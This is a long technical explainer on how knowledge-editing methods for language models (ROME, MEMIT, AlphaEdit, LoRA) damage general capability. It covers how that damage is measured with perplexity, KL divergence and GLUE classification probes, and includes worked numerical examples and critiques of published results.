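# Measuring general capability loss after knowledge editing in language models

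## What knowledge editing changes, and why edit tests do not measure general capability

Knowledge editing techniques change what a trained language model outputs about chosen facts without retraining it. A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) given the text so far. Its knowledge is stored in its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training sets. Some of that knowledge is wrong from the start, and some goes out of date. Retraining a large model to correct a handful of facts is too expensive, so researchers have built editors, which are algorithms that compute a small change to the weights and apply it. The model also uses these weights for arithmetic, grammar, summarizing and everything else it does, so a change meant for one fact can damage those abilities too.

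Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, (s, r, o). *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) describes an edit as replacing this triple with (s, r, o\*), which has the same subject and relation but a new object. For example, a model that knows the American football player Percy Snow should continue the prompt "Percy Snow, the" with "linebacker". The edit makes it continue with "goaltender". Here s is Percy Snow, r is the position he plays, o is linebacker and o\* is goaltender.

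### How the editors work

The survey *Editing the Mind of Giants* (Hsueh, Huang and colleagues, 2024) divides editing methods into those that modify the model's parameters and those that leave them unchanged and add an external memory, extra modules or a prompt. The capability loss discussed here comes from modifying the original parameters.

The simplest way to edit a model's weights is constrained fine-tuning, which trains the model a little further on the edit prompt alone until the new object becomes likely. After each training step, the algorithm pushes every weight back to within a small distance ε of its original value. In the ROME paper's version for GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, only one layer's weights change and ε is 0.0005. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, found that fine-tuning without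 such a limit degraded the model immediately.

MEND (Model Editor Networks with Gradient Decomposition) uses a second network that takes the gradient from ordinary fine-tuning, in low-rank form, and converts it into a weight change. Training this network takes hours to days, after which an edit takes about a tenth of a second.

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) needs no such training. It treats certain layers of the transformer, the standard architecture of language models, as lookup tables. A transformer alternates attention layers, which move information between tokens, with feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. To find where a model recalls a fact, Meng and colleagues added noise to the subject's representation, restored one internal state at a time, and recorded which restorations brought back the right answer. Feed-forward layers in the middle of the network, at the last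 token of the subject's name, mattered most. ROME treats the second weight matrix W of one such layer as a table that maps a key vector k, which represents the subject, to a value vector v = Wk, which encodes the subject's properties.

To edit a fact, ROME first computes the key k\* by averaging the layer's internal activity over several short texts that end in the subject's name. It then searches by gradient descent for a value v\* that would make the model predict the new object, with a penalty for changing how the model continues "Percy Snow is a". Finally it writes the pair into the matrix:

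$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

Ŵ is the edited matrix. C summarizes the keys the layer normally receives by summing each key multiplied by its own transpose, and ROME estimates it from 100,000 samples of Wikipedia text. The vector Λ is the scaled difference between the wanted value and the present one. Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives exactly v\*, so the edit stores the new fact exactly. For any other key k, the output shifts by Λ times the number (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk. The factor C⁻¹ keeps the total disturbance over typical keys as small as the new fact allows but does not guarantee that it is zero, and these small shifts can add up over many edits.

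MEMIT extends the idea to many facts at once. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, derived this update for a single layer:

$$\Delta = R\,K_1^{\top}\left(C_0 + K_1K_1^{\top}\right)^{-1}$$

Each column of K₁ is the key of a new fact, and the matching column of R is the difference between the wanted value and the layer's current output for that key. C₀ is λ times the average of kkᵀ over ordinary text, so λ sets the weight of the old associations relative to the new ones. A typical λ is 15,000. Raising it preserved more of the original model's behaviour but made the edits less successful. MEMIT spreads the change over several layers, such as layers 3 to 8 in the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains that ROME and MEMIT both try to preserve old associations while memorizing new ones, but ROME forces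 the new fact to fit exactly, whereas MEMIT fits new facts by least squares, which makes batch edits possible.

*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) adds a projection to this. It collects the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia in a matrix K₀ and finds directions in which those keys have almost no component (eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ with eigenvalues below 0.01). A matrix P projects every update onto these directions. Then ΔPK₀ is close to zero and (W + ΔP)K₀ is close to WK₀, so the layer returns nearly the same values as before for all the sampled facts. Another term in the objective penalizes disturbing earlier edits. If the eigenvalues were exactly zero, the protection would be exact, but only for the sampled facts. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, point out that the editor computes P once, from a fixed snapshot of preserved knowledge. The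 projection protects a key that arises during arithmetic only to the extent that the key lies in directions the sample covered.

Three more editors appear in the literature on capability loss. KN (Knowledge Neurons) uses gradients to find neurons that seem to express a fact and adds scaled word embeddings to the weights at those neurons. PMET takes both the attention and feed-forward layers into account. Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024) proposed RECT in *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*. RECT keeps only the entries of an update that are largest relative to the weights they change and sets the rest to zero.

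### One edit, many edits, and how they go in

Single editing applies one update to a fresh model. Sequential editing applies successive updates to the same model, so their effects accumulate. In either case, an update can write one fact or a batch, depending on the editor. ROME writes one fact at a time, while MEND and MEMIT accept batches. The number of edits therefore does not determine the number of updates. Writing 3,000 facts takes 30 updates in batches of 100, but 3,000 updates with ROME. When Meng and colleagues compared editors at 10,000 edits, MEMIT wrote all the facts together and ROME wrote them in succession. Their comparison is fair for judging what each editor can deliver, but not for judging how much damage each update does.

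Most experiments draw their edits from one of two datasets. CounterFact, released with ROME, has 21,919 records, and its new objects are deliberately false. A false object starts out improbable, whereas an edit to a true fact may succeed easily because the model already assigned it some probability. Each record holds the edit prompt, two paraphrases, ten "neighbourhood" prompts about other subjects for which the old object is correct, and some open-ended generation prompts. In the Percy Snow record, one of the paraphrases ends with "Percy Snow plays in the position of", and the neighbourhood prompts are about other linebackers, such as Clay Matthews Jr. and Mike Curtis.

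ZsRE (Zero-Shot Relation Extraction) consists of questions, such as "Who was the architect of Villa Kampen?", and their answers. Each record also has a rephrased question and one unrelated question from elsewhere in the dataset. The question form is a drawback for models that only continue text. Gupta and colleagues edited facts in question form and then tested them as sentence completions ("The architect of Villa Kampen is"). The model failed to give the right answer in about 70% of cases, although the edit had succeeded on the original question.

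### The three edit tests

Researchers judge an edit by its success, generalization and locality. Edit success (also "efficacy" or "reliability") is the share of edited facts for which the model gives, or prefers, the new object on the edit prompt. Generalization is the same share measured on paraphrases of that prompt. Locality (also "specificity") is the share of unrelated or neighbouring facts for which the model's answer stays the same.

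ZsRE and CounterFact score answers differently. On ZsRE, the right answer must be the model's most probable output. CounterFact compares only two candidates. An edit succeeds if P(o\*) > P(o) on the edit prompt, and a neighbourhood prompt passes if P(o) > P(o\*). Neither dataset's locality score directly checks whether the model's answers stayed the same after the edit. If either did, an unedited model would score 100% on it, but Fang and colleagues report that Llama 3 scores 89.5% on CounterFact and 31.9% on ZsRE before any edit.

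### Why locality cannot stand in for general capability

High locality does not show that the rest of the model is intact. Meng and colleagues tested neighbours close to the edited subject because an edit is most likely to affect those by accident, which is a sensible way to detect that kind of error. But all ten locality prompts for Percy Snow are about the position some other linebacker plays, and none requires arithmetic, a judgement of grammar or the summary of a conversation. Hsueh and colleagues note that the test also misses factual side effects outside the locality set. For example, a model taught that the Louvre is in London may start to produce "London" in unrelated contexts.

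The answers are also very short. A locality prompt stops just before the object, and the test covers the next word or two. Suppose a damaged model got one token in a hundred wrong, with errors independent of each other. It would pass 99% of one-token tests but write a hundred-token solution to a maths problem without an error only 37% of the time.

Then there is the comparison of two candidates. If an edit cuts the probability of "linebacker" from 0.4 to 0.0002 and leaves "goaltender" at 0.0001, the prompt still passes, though the model would now almost never say either. And a model that has lost all relevant knowledge should prefer the right candidate about half the time, so the floor of the test is near 50%, not zero. Results from Meng and colleagues for GPT-J after 10,000 CounterFact edits show what this does to the scores (all in per cent):

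| Editor | Edit success | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (unedited) | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 |
| Fine-tuning with weight decay | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 |
| MEND | 15.7 | 18.5 | 83.0 |
| ROME | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 |
| MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |

ROME's scores in the table are what guessing at random between the two candidates would produce, yet on edit success alone the ROME-edited model looks better than the unedited one. The ZsRE test requires the right answer to rank first among all possible outputs. After 10,000 ZsRE edits, ROME's locality was 0.9%, compared with 27.0% for the unedited model. MEND has the best locality of any editor in the table because it left the model almost unchanged and wrote almost none of the facts.

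The fine-tuned model has the highest edit success, but Meng and colleagues describe its free text as a "complete generation failure". Its locality fell to 46.9%, but that score alone does not identify the generation failure. In the ROME paper's experiments on GPT-2 XL, MEND had a lower locality of 37.9%, yet the variety of the generated text stayed almost at its unedited level. The two results come from different models and different numbers of edits, so they are not a controlled comparison. They do show that a model can still write normally when an edit also changes neighbouring facts, and that a model with better locality can be unable to write at all.

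ZsRE scores answers more strictly but is still a weak test of damage, because its unrelated question is drawn at random from a vast range of facts and the model usually gets it wrong even without editing. Unedited GPT-2 XL scored 24.2%, and after single edits every editor in the ROME paper's comparison scored between 23.2% and 24.9%. Meng and colleagues concluded that this score is "not a sensitive measure of model damage". It drops when a model is severely damaged, as ROME's 0.9% shows, but lesser harm can easily go undetected.

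In more extreme cases, some editors reduce a model to chance accuracy on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, while edit success stays at 1.00, and one edit scored perfect locality in a model that had collapsed.

### General capability loss

General capability is a model's performance on tasks that do not involve the edited facts, and general capability loss is a drop in that performance after editing. Gupta and colleagues observed that editing research had assumed that editing left this performance intact, and that to their knowledge no earlier work had tried to measure the effect on other tasks directly. Gu and colleagues, working at the same time, tested edited models on eight tasks and found that general abilities could fall steeply even when editing improved the model's factual accuracy.

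The loss takes two forms. In gradual decline, the model still works but loses some ability as edits accumulate. In collapse, it loses nearly all ability, and its task scores fall to zero or to the level of guessing. When Gupta and colleagues applied ROME edits one after another, the model declined slowly and then collapsed, sometimes after 100 edits and sometimes after as many as 1,000. At that point it forgot almost all its earlier edits and could no longer do any of the tests. They traced the collapse to individual updates, which they named disabling edits. On average, a disabling edit moved the layer's weights about 400 times as far as a normal one. Running any task is likely to reveal such a collapse. Gradual decline is harder to measure because it may lower the score on one task by a few points and leave another unchanged.

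To detect either form, researchers use probes, which are measurements taken before and after editing. Four kinds are common. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts ordinary text. Short classification tasks, mostly from the GLUE collection, require the model to choose a label, such as whether a film review is positive. Knowledge and reasoning benchmarks include MMLU and GSM8K, the latter a set of school-level maths problems that need several steps. Fluency and repetition scores are calculated from text the edited model writes, and detect when it has begun to repeat itself.

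## Perplexity on ordinary text

Perplexity needs no questions, no answer key and no generated text, which makes it the cheapest of the four kinds of probe. A researcher runs the model over some ordinary sentences and records the probability it gives to each token that comes next. For a text of N tokens x₁ to x_N,

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

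Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.05. Their negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 2.30 and 3.00, which average 1.84, so the perplexity is e to the power 1.84, or 6.3. A model that spread its probability evenly over k tokens at every step, always including the right one, would have a perplexity of k, so 6.3 corresponds to a choice among about six equally likely tokens. If an edit cuts the third probability from 0.1 to 0.001 and leaves the other three unchanged, the average rises to 3.00 and the perplexity more than triples, to 20.

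Changes in perplexity are easier to compare as changes in its logarithm, the average negative log-probability per token, which is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Doubling the perplexity always adds 0.69 nats per token. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, applied 1,000 edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model with about seven billion parameters, and in one experiment the model's perplexity rose from 9.80 to 28.96. That is an average increase of ln(28.96/9.80) = 1.08 nats per token. If the edits had harmed every token equally, each would have kept about a third of its former probability. But damage to only 5% of the tokens could produce the same rise if the probability of each fell by a factor of about 2.6 billion, or 21.7 nats. If 20% of the tokens were damaged, a factor of 225 would be enough. The average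 is the same in all three cases, so it cannot be used to tell which one happened.

Perplexity is also computed with the true text before each token, so a bad prediction never affects the context for the next one. When a model generates text, its mistakes become part of the context for later tokens. A model can therefore have a tolerable perplexity and still produce text that deteriorates after a few sentences.

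### Why a single value means little

Perplexity depends on the text used to measure it. Plain news prose is easier to predict than verse, and text from the model's training data is easier still.

Perplexity also depends on passage length, because the model has no context at the start. Suppose the loss is 10 nats on the first token and 3 on every later token. A 25-token passage then has an average loss of 3.28 nats and a perplexity of 26.6, while a 1,000-token passage has a perplexity of 20.2. In real text the gap is usually wider, since later tokens also get easier to predict as context builds up.

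Perplexity also depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. If two models give a sentence the same probability, with a negative logarithm of 90 nats, but the first model's tokenizer cuts it into 25 tokens and the second's into 30, the averages are 3.6 and 3.0 nats per token and the perplexities are 36.6 and 20.1. The first model's perplexity is almost twice as high, although both models predict the sentence equally well.

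When a researcher scores the same model on the same text before and after editing, the passage length and tokenizer are also the same, so any change in perplexity comes from the weights. Differences between models, or between values from different papers, may also reflect differences in text, passage length or tokenizer.

### The ME-PPL texts and the correlation study

*The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) proposed measuring perplexity after every edit, because running benchmarks each time takes far too long. The paper's theoretical reason for choosing perplexity is that training minimizes its logarithm. If perplexity rises on text like the training data, the model has lost some of what it learned in training.

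ME-PPL (Model Editing-Perplexity) is a set of 10,000 English sentences, averaging 22.64 words, built to measure perplexity after model editing. Half come from OpenWebText, a quarter from the web crawl C4, a tenth from Wikipedia and the rest from news, books and other collections, in proportions that imitate a typical training mix. Its creators split the source texts into sentences, kept those with more than ten words and sampled randomly from each source. They also made subsets of 1,000 and 50 sentences. Because every sentence is English prose, the score is unlikely to reflect damage to other languages or to programming.

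To test the proxy, Yang and colleagues edited three base models (GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 2 7B) to produce versions of each at 23 levels of perplexity. They spaced twenty levels as evenly as they could between the unedited value and 1,000, and added three more near 5,000, 10,000 and 50,000. The editing method and the number of edits could vary between versions. One ROME edit raised a Llama 2 model's perplexity to 9,613, whereas 18 successive rounds of constrained fine-tuning raised another's to only 97.

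Yang and colleagues then tested the edited models on up to six tasks. They used LAMBADA (supplying the last word of a passage), HellaSwag (picking the most sensible of four endings) and PIQA (picking one of two answers about everyday physics) for all three base models. They tested only Llama 2 on Natural Questions, the reading test SQuAD 2.0 and four of the 57 subjects in MMLU, which were too hard for the weaker models. They used Spearman's rank correlation to measure how closely the models' order by perplexity matched their order by task score. Higher perplexity went with lower scores in every combination of base model and task, with p-values below 0.01. The correlation was weaker for Natural Questions and SQuAD 2.0, where scores reached their minimum early while perplexity kept rising.

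This is good evidence that perplexity detects collapse, but much weaker evidence that it tracks gradual decline. If the twenty lower levels were evenly spaced, neighbouring levels were almost 50 points apart, and only one or two of the 23 were within three times the unedited value. The correlation can be strong over a range from about 50 to 50,000 even if it is weak between 50 and 150. Yang and colleagues intend the measure for monitoring "drastic change" in one edited model, and warn against using it to rank the abilities of different models.

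They used the same results to set the threshold for collapse at a perplexity of 1,000. That is about 15 times the unedited value for GPT-2 XL, 20 times for GPT-J and 27 times for Llama 2. For Anand's Qwen model, which starts at 9.80, it would be 102 times. The threshold is therefore far more lenient for some models than for others.

Papers report different perplexities even on the same text. For the 50 sentences, *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) gives 68.77 for unedited GPT-2 XL, 49.04 for GPT-J and 33.18 for Llama 2. *Resolving UnderEdit & OverEdit with Iterative & Neighbor-Assisted Model Editing* (Baghel, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) gives 54.66, 39.80 and 30.63 for the same models and sentences, and another of its tables lists 33.69 for Llama 2. Neither paper explains the difference. They may have averaged differently. If two sentences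 of equal length have perplexities of 20 and 80, pooling their tokens gives 40, but averaging the two perplexities gives 50. Differences in first-token handling and numerical precision could also contribute.

### Screening single edits for collapse

A perplexity probe takes seconds, so researchers can test edits one at a time. Yang and colleagues did this and found that a single edit can wreck a model. They ran four editors (constrained fine-tuning, MEND, ROME and MEMIT) on the three base models, with edits from both CounterFact and ZsRE. They applied each edit to a fresh copy of the model, then measured perplexity on the 50-sentence set. The experiment took about 43 days on one A100 GPU. If every record ran in every combination, that is roughly ten seconds per edit, including the editing.

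Collapse appeared in all three models when ROME made edits from CounterFact. Its edits to GPT-J from ZsRE produced no anomalies.

| Model | Edits that caused collapse, of 21,919 | Perplexity, unedited | Highest perplexity after one edit | LAMBADA accuracy before and after that edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 77 | 68.39 | 179,838 | 44.6%, 0.0% |
| GPT-J | 85 | 50.34 | 184,391 | 61.4%, 0.0% |
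| Llama 2 7B | 21 | 37.25 | 7,751 | 68.1%, 0.1% |

The worst model of each family also fell close to guessing on PIQA and HellaSwag. GPT-J went from 75.4% to 51.9% on PIQA, where guessing gives 50%. The perplexities of the two GPT models can be compared with that of a model that ignores the text and gives every token the same probability. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so such a model would have a perplexity of 50,257. A perplexity of 179,838 is worse, which means the collapsed model puts its probability on the wrong tokens rather than spreading it evenly.

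Such edits make up at most 0.4% of the dataset, which helps to explain why earlier experiments missed them. A random sample of 100 CounterFact edits, each applied to a fresh copy of GPT-J, would have a 68% chance of including none of the 85. An average over thousands of edits would show hardly any effect. Locality scores would not have revealed the damage either. One edit to GPT-2 XL changed the maker of a product called Motion from Apple to Microsoft and scored perfect locality, but the model's perplexity was 6,275 and its PIQA accuracy 54.6%. The model was still working well after an edit that moved Vanderbilt University from Nashville to Toronto, with a perplexity of 68.38 and a PIQA accuracy of 70.8%, even though that edit scored zero on locality.

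The collapse cases overlap between models and total 107 distinct edits, which Yang and colleagues collected as HardCF, a test set for editing methods. In nearly all the cases for the two GPT models, the subject is a single common word at the start of the prompt. One example is "Canada is a part of the", where the edit changes the object from NATO to FIFA. In the Llama 2 cases, the subjects end in a full stop, as in "Call Cobbs, Jr.".

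The GPT models collapsed because of a mismatch in ROME's code. The published update uses only the key k\*, averaged over several contexts. *Rebuilding ROME* (Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli, 2024) and *Understanding the Collapse* independently found that the code used this averaged key in some places and the key of the bare prompt in others. The two keys are normally similar. But when the subject is the first token, its representation in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J is unlike that of any later token, and the denominator of the update is close to zero, which makes the weight change very large. In GPT-2 XL, the denominator averaged 0.04 for the collapse cases and 9.60 for normal ones. Llama 2 is protected from this fault because its tokenizer puts a special token in front of every text. Without that token, it collapses on such subjects too. Llama 2's own 21 collapse cases, with the full stops, remain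 unexplained.

Using the averaged key throughout lowered the highest perplexity over the GPT-2 XL collapse cases from 26,085 to 70.71, close to the unedited model's 68.77. But only 5.2% of those edits succeeded, because the test prompt without a prefix still produced the unusual first-token key. Putting a random prefix before the test prompt raised success to 100%. Perplexity on ordinary text measures only harm, so an editor that changes nothing can score very well on it.

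Yang and colleagues also applied the 107 HardCF edits in succession to each model, and the model collapsed within 60 edits in nearly every pairing of editor and model. ROME took Llama 2 to a perplexity of 1.19 × 10¹¹, a rise of 21.9 nats on the average token, so losses as large as those in the 5% example do occur, at least in ruined models. One of the two exceptions was MEMIT on GPT-2 XL, which ended at 72.92, but only 23 of the 107 edits succeeded. The other was constrained fine-tuning on GPT-J, which raised perplexity from 50.34 to 268.61. That is below the threshold of 1,000, but it is more than five times the original value, and the correlation study had already found damage on the tasks at that level. On 107 ordinary CounterFact edits, ROME and MEMIT kept perplexity stable, although MEMIT left Llama 2 at about 100, also below the threshold, with clear losses on some tasks.

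Other researchers have also found the probe useful for detecting collapse. Baghel and colleagues tried repeating the same batch of 1,000 edits to make more of them succeed. One pass of MEMIT raised Llama 2's perplexity on the 50 sentences from 30.63 to 42.10, and a second pass raised it to about 9,370. Meanwhile, the two-candidate locality score rose from 67.3% to 70.7%, so the second pass would have counted as an improvement on that score alone.

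### When perplexity and MMLU disagree

In a study of how editing affects a model's reliance on retrieved documents, Anand measured both perplexity and MMLU accuracy on 57 checkpoints of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The study applied edits from CounterFact using MEMIT, AlphaEdit and LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which fine-tunes a model by training a small low-rank addition to its weights. Anand chose conservative settings for a "gentle" LoRA based only on edit success and locality. One control added only random noise to the weights, at five different strengths. Another gave each edit the target of a different edit, producing mismatched facts.

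| Treatment, 1,000 edits or equivalent | Perplexity | Rise, nats per token | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.80 | 0 | 0.6275 |
| MEMIT | 11.49 | 0.16 | 0.6050 |
| MEMIT with mismatched targets | 14.65 | 0.40 | 0.2825 |
| Strongest random noise | 25.97 | 0.97 | 0.3725 |
| Gentle LoRA | 28.96 | 1.08 | 0.6275 |
| AlphaEdit | 30.70 | 1.14 | 0.2750 |
| Aggressive LoRA | 39.23 | 1.39 | 0.6100 |

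Gentle LoRA and AlphaEdit differ by 0.06 nats in log perplexity, but gentle LoRA answers MMLU as accurately as the unedited model, while AlphaEdit barely beats the 0.25 expected from guessing among four options. Adding noise lowered MMLU accuracy by 25 points, even though the resulting perplexity was slightly lower than gentle LoRA's. A perplexity cutoff of 20 would reject both LoRA models and accept the MEMIT model with mismatched targets, which has lost nearly all the ability that MMLU measures.

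The failure looks less arbitrary across the full set of checkpoints. Anand also ran AlphaEdit with the edits in other orders and with other batch sizes. From best to worst, the five runs of 1,000 edits have perplexities of 11.90, 15.31, 30.70, 63.06 and 1,766, and their MMLU scores are 0.5750, 0.5175, 0.2750, 0.2275 and 0.2450. Accuracy falls steadily as perplexity rises until it reaches the level of guessing, where the small differences are due to chance. The noise follows almost the same curve, with scores of 0.5600 at a perplexity of 11.90 and 0.5250 at 15.68, and MEMIT with proper targets fits it too. The LoRA models lie far off the curve on one side, and MEMIT with mismatched targets lies far off it on the other. In these data, perplexity ranks the damage fairly well within one kind of weight change, but not reliably across different kinds.

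Anand gives no breakdown by token and does not name the text, so the reason models with equal perplexity differ is a matter of conjecture. One guess is that LoRA changed the style of text the model expects. It trained the model on short statements of fact, and afterwards the model may give less probability to how ordinary prose begins, continues and ends. That would not affect its choice between A, B, C and D. The timing fits this guess, because a sudden rise in perplexity followed by a slow one looks more like a change of style than a steady loss of knowledge. After 100 edits, gentle LoRA's perplexity had already reached 22.07, three quarters of its final rise in nats, and MMLU was also 0.6275 at that point.

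Overconfidence could also explain the rise in perplexity. Suppose the model gives three continuations probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and editing sharpens these to 0.885, 0.111 and 0.004. The model's first choice stays the same, but whenever the third continuation is the true one, the loss rises from 2.3 to 5.5 nats. Perplexity can therefore rise even if every answer on a multiple-choice test stays the same. For gentle LoRA, there is some evidence against this explanation. The expected calibration error on MMLU, which compares the model's confidence with its accuracy, barely changed (0.2962 before editing and 0.2987 after), though the model could still have become overconfident on ordinary prose.

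AlphaEdit and the noise may have the opposite effect from a change in style, harming the model's answers to questions while leaving most easy next tokens predictable. Both alter feed-forward weights that the model uses in every context, and a modest error in each of several layers could disrupt a chain of computation that a question needs. This is also a guess. Splitting the rise in perplexity by token type and position would be a simple way to test all three explanations.

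The comparison has two limitations. Every MMLU score is a multiple of 1/400, which suggests a sample of 400 questions and a standard error of about 2.4 points. MEMIT's drop of 2.25 points could therefore be chance, though AlphaEdit's drop of 35 points could not. Anand also estimated the statistics that MEMIT and AlphaEdit use from 20,000 samples instead of the usual 100,000, and AlphaEdit might do better with the full number. Even so, models with nearly the same perplexity had very different MMLU scores.

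### KL divergence from the unedited model

Perplexity looks only at the token that actually came next. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole distribution over next tokens, before and after editing:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, P^*) = \sum_{w} P(w)\,\ln\frac{P(w)}{P^*(w)}$$

P is the unedited model's distribution, P\* is the edited model's, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The rise in log perplexity, in nats per token, is the average of ln(P/P\*) over the tokens that occur in the text. KL divergence averages the same logarithm over the whole vocabulary, weighting each token by the probability the unedited model gave it. Suppose three candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 before an edit and 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 after it. If the text continues with the first, perplexity does not change, but the divergence is 0.04 nats. Gains and losses on different tokens can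 also cancel in perplexity, but not in KL divergence, which is never negative.

Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, proposed this divergence as an additional locality score. CounterFact's score compares only two candidate answers, so it doesn't detect when an edit that moves the Louvre to Rome also makes "Vatican" more likely. They computed the divergence on CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts after single edits. On GPT-2 XL, constrained fine-tuning, ROME and MEMIT had similar ordinary locality scores of 0.71, 0.76 and 0.77. Their divergences were 7.2, 1.5 and 0.29 millionths, so fine-tuning disturbed the predictions about 25 times as much as MEMIT.

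They also put the edited statement before each prompt to see whether mentioning the edit would draw out side effects. ROME's locality on GPT-2 XL fell to 0.14. The unedited model's locality also fell, from 0.78 to 0.52, so part of the drop comes from the added sentence rather than the edit. ROME's KL divergence rose 22-fold, to 33 millionths, while fine-tuning's rose only from 7.2 to 9.5 millionths. Fine-tuning had the largest divergence of the three on plain prompts, but ROME had the largest once the prompt mentioned the edit. The choice of text therefore affects KL divergence as well as perplexity.

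The reported divergences are too small to be correct. With the statement in front, the old object's average probability lead over the new one fell from 0.08 in the unedited model to −0.38 after ROME. By Pinsker's inequality, a shift of that size requires an average divergence of at least 0.1 nats, about 3,000 times the reported figure. Most likely, the code divided the sum by the vocabulary size, about 50,000, which would make the true value about 1.7 nats. This explanation is inferred from the numbers, but if it is right, comparisons between editors on the same model still hold.

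These prompts all concern facts near the edit, so the published figures measure locality more than general capability. The same formula works on any text, including ME-PPL, but it requires running both models and comparing full distributions. It would detect smaller changes than perplexity does. It would not show whether a change is harmful, because a new style and a lost skill both shift the edited model's distributions away from the original's. For that reason, it would probably not have distinguished gentle LoRA from AlphaEdit either.

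### Masked diffusion models

Perplexity suits models that generate text from left to right, because its formula multiplies the probabilities they compute. Masked diffusion models learn to fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a passage, using the words on both sides. They generate text by starting from a row of masks and revealing tokens over several steps, so they have no single left-to-right chain of probabilities to put into the formula. Researchers instead hide random parts of the text many times, score the model's predictions and average the results. This average estimates a lower bound on the text's log-probability, and therefore an upper bound on perplexity, with some sampling noise.

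Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, adapted MEMIT, AlphaEdit and PMET to these models and decided against measuring perplexity because noise in the estimates would obscure small changes. The concern is reasonable, since MEMIT's effect on Anand's Qwen model was 0.16 nats. If the estimates before and after editing each had an independent error of 0.1 nats, their difference would have an error of 0.14 nats. Using the same masks both times would cancel part of the noise, but the comparison would still be between two bounds.

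Park and Jo instead measured accuracy on six tasks: four from GLUE, another inference test, and MMLU. Every answer is one token long, so the model only has to fill a single mask, and the measurement doesn't require the probability of a whole text. After MEMIT edits, with and without their correction for longer answers, average accuracy across the six tasks stayed within 0.5 points of its unedited value for the model LLaDA and within 1.8 points for the model Dream.

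## Short classification tasks from GLUE, and what 200 examples can detect

Four of the six tasks that Park and Jo chose come from GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), a collection of English tasks for comparing language models. In these four, the model reads a sentence or a pair of texts and chooses between two labels. The tasks test whether an edited model can still make judgements about a text, while perplexity measures how well it predicts one. The judgements rarely involve an edited fact.

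| Task | Judgement | Sample item | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (Stanford Sentiment Treebank) | Is a film review positive or negative? | "excruciatingly unfunny and pitifully unromantic" | Negative |
| MRPC (Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus) | Do two news sentences mean the same? | Both sentences report that a rise in June sales "did not materialize"; one quotes the finance chief, the other the company | Yes |
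| CoLA (Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability) | Is a sentence acceptable English? | "Bill pushed Harry off the sofa for hours." | No |
| RTE (Recognizing Textual Entailment) | Does a statement follow from a passage? | The passage calls the gastric bypass the most common operation for obesity; the statement is "Obesity is medically treated." | True |

The sample items come from the prompts Gupta and colleagues used in the study that set the pattern for this kind of probe. They call the entailment task NLI (natural language inference), but they cite the RTE papers for it.

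Some of the tasks are more clear-cut than others. Most readers would agree on the label for the film review. In MRPC, the two sentences about June sales count as paraphrases even though they name different speakers. Two sentences about a Mr McDevitt taking control of policing do not, because one adds the place and the other adds who appointed him. Even a capable model will mislabel many such pairs.

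### How a base model answers

GPT-2 XL and GPT-J are base models, trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. Gupta and colleagues found that neither could produce correct answers when given the question alone, so they used few-shot prompts, which put several solved examples before the new item. The SST-2 prompt has four reviews, each followed by the word "Sentiment" and its label. The test review comes next, followed by "Sentiment" with no label, so the natural continuation is a label. The CoLA prompt works the same way with six solved examples, and the entailment prompt has three.

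An edited model can fail such a test because it can no longer tell a good review from a bad one, or because it can no longer pick up the format from the examples. Both failures produce the same score, but a loss of format would affect every task at once.

The answers printed in the entailment prompt appear to be reversed. One passage states that Cyrus captured Babylon without a battle, but the prompt marks the statement that Babylon surrendered without a battle as false. The other two examples are also reversed. GLUE's usual files code entailment as 0 and its absence as 1, so a script that took 0 to mean "false" would produce this error. If the same script coded the test items, a model would have to copy the reversed labels to score well, and the task would measure following the examples more than understanding. The mistake may exist only in the printed prompt, but until someone checks, the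 entailment results deserve less weight than the other three.

Researchers also have to decide how to read the model's answer. They can let the model write freely and look for a label in its output, giving no credit if it writes something else, or they can force a choice among the labels. *EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei et al., 2026) forces a choice by computing the average log-probability per token that the model gives to each possible label and taking the label with the highest average as the answer. This yields an answer even from a model that would never write any of the labels, so it can't detect that failure. CounterFact's comparison of two candidates has the same limitation.

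### How F1 depends on the wrong answers

Gupta and colleagues scored the tasks with F1 rather than accuracy. F1 treats one label as the positive class, for example "yes":

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

TP (true positives) is the number of "yes" items the model gets right, FP (false positives) is the number of "no" items it answers with "yes", and FN (false negatives) is the number of "yes" items it misses. The "no" items it gets right do not appear in the formula.

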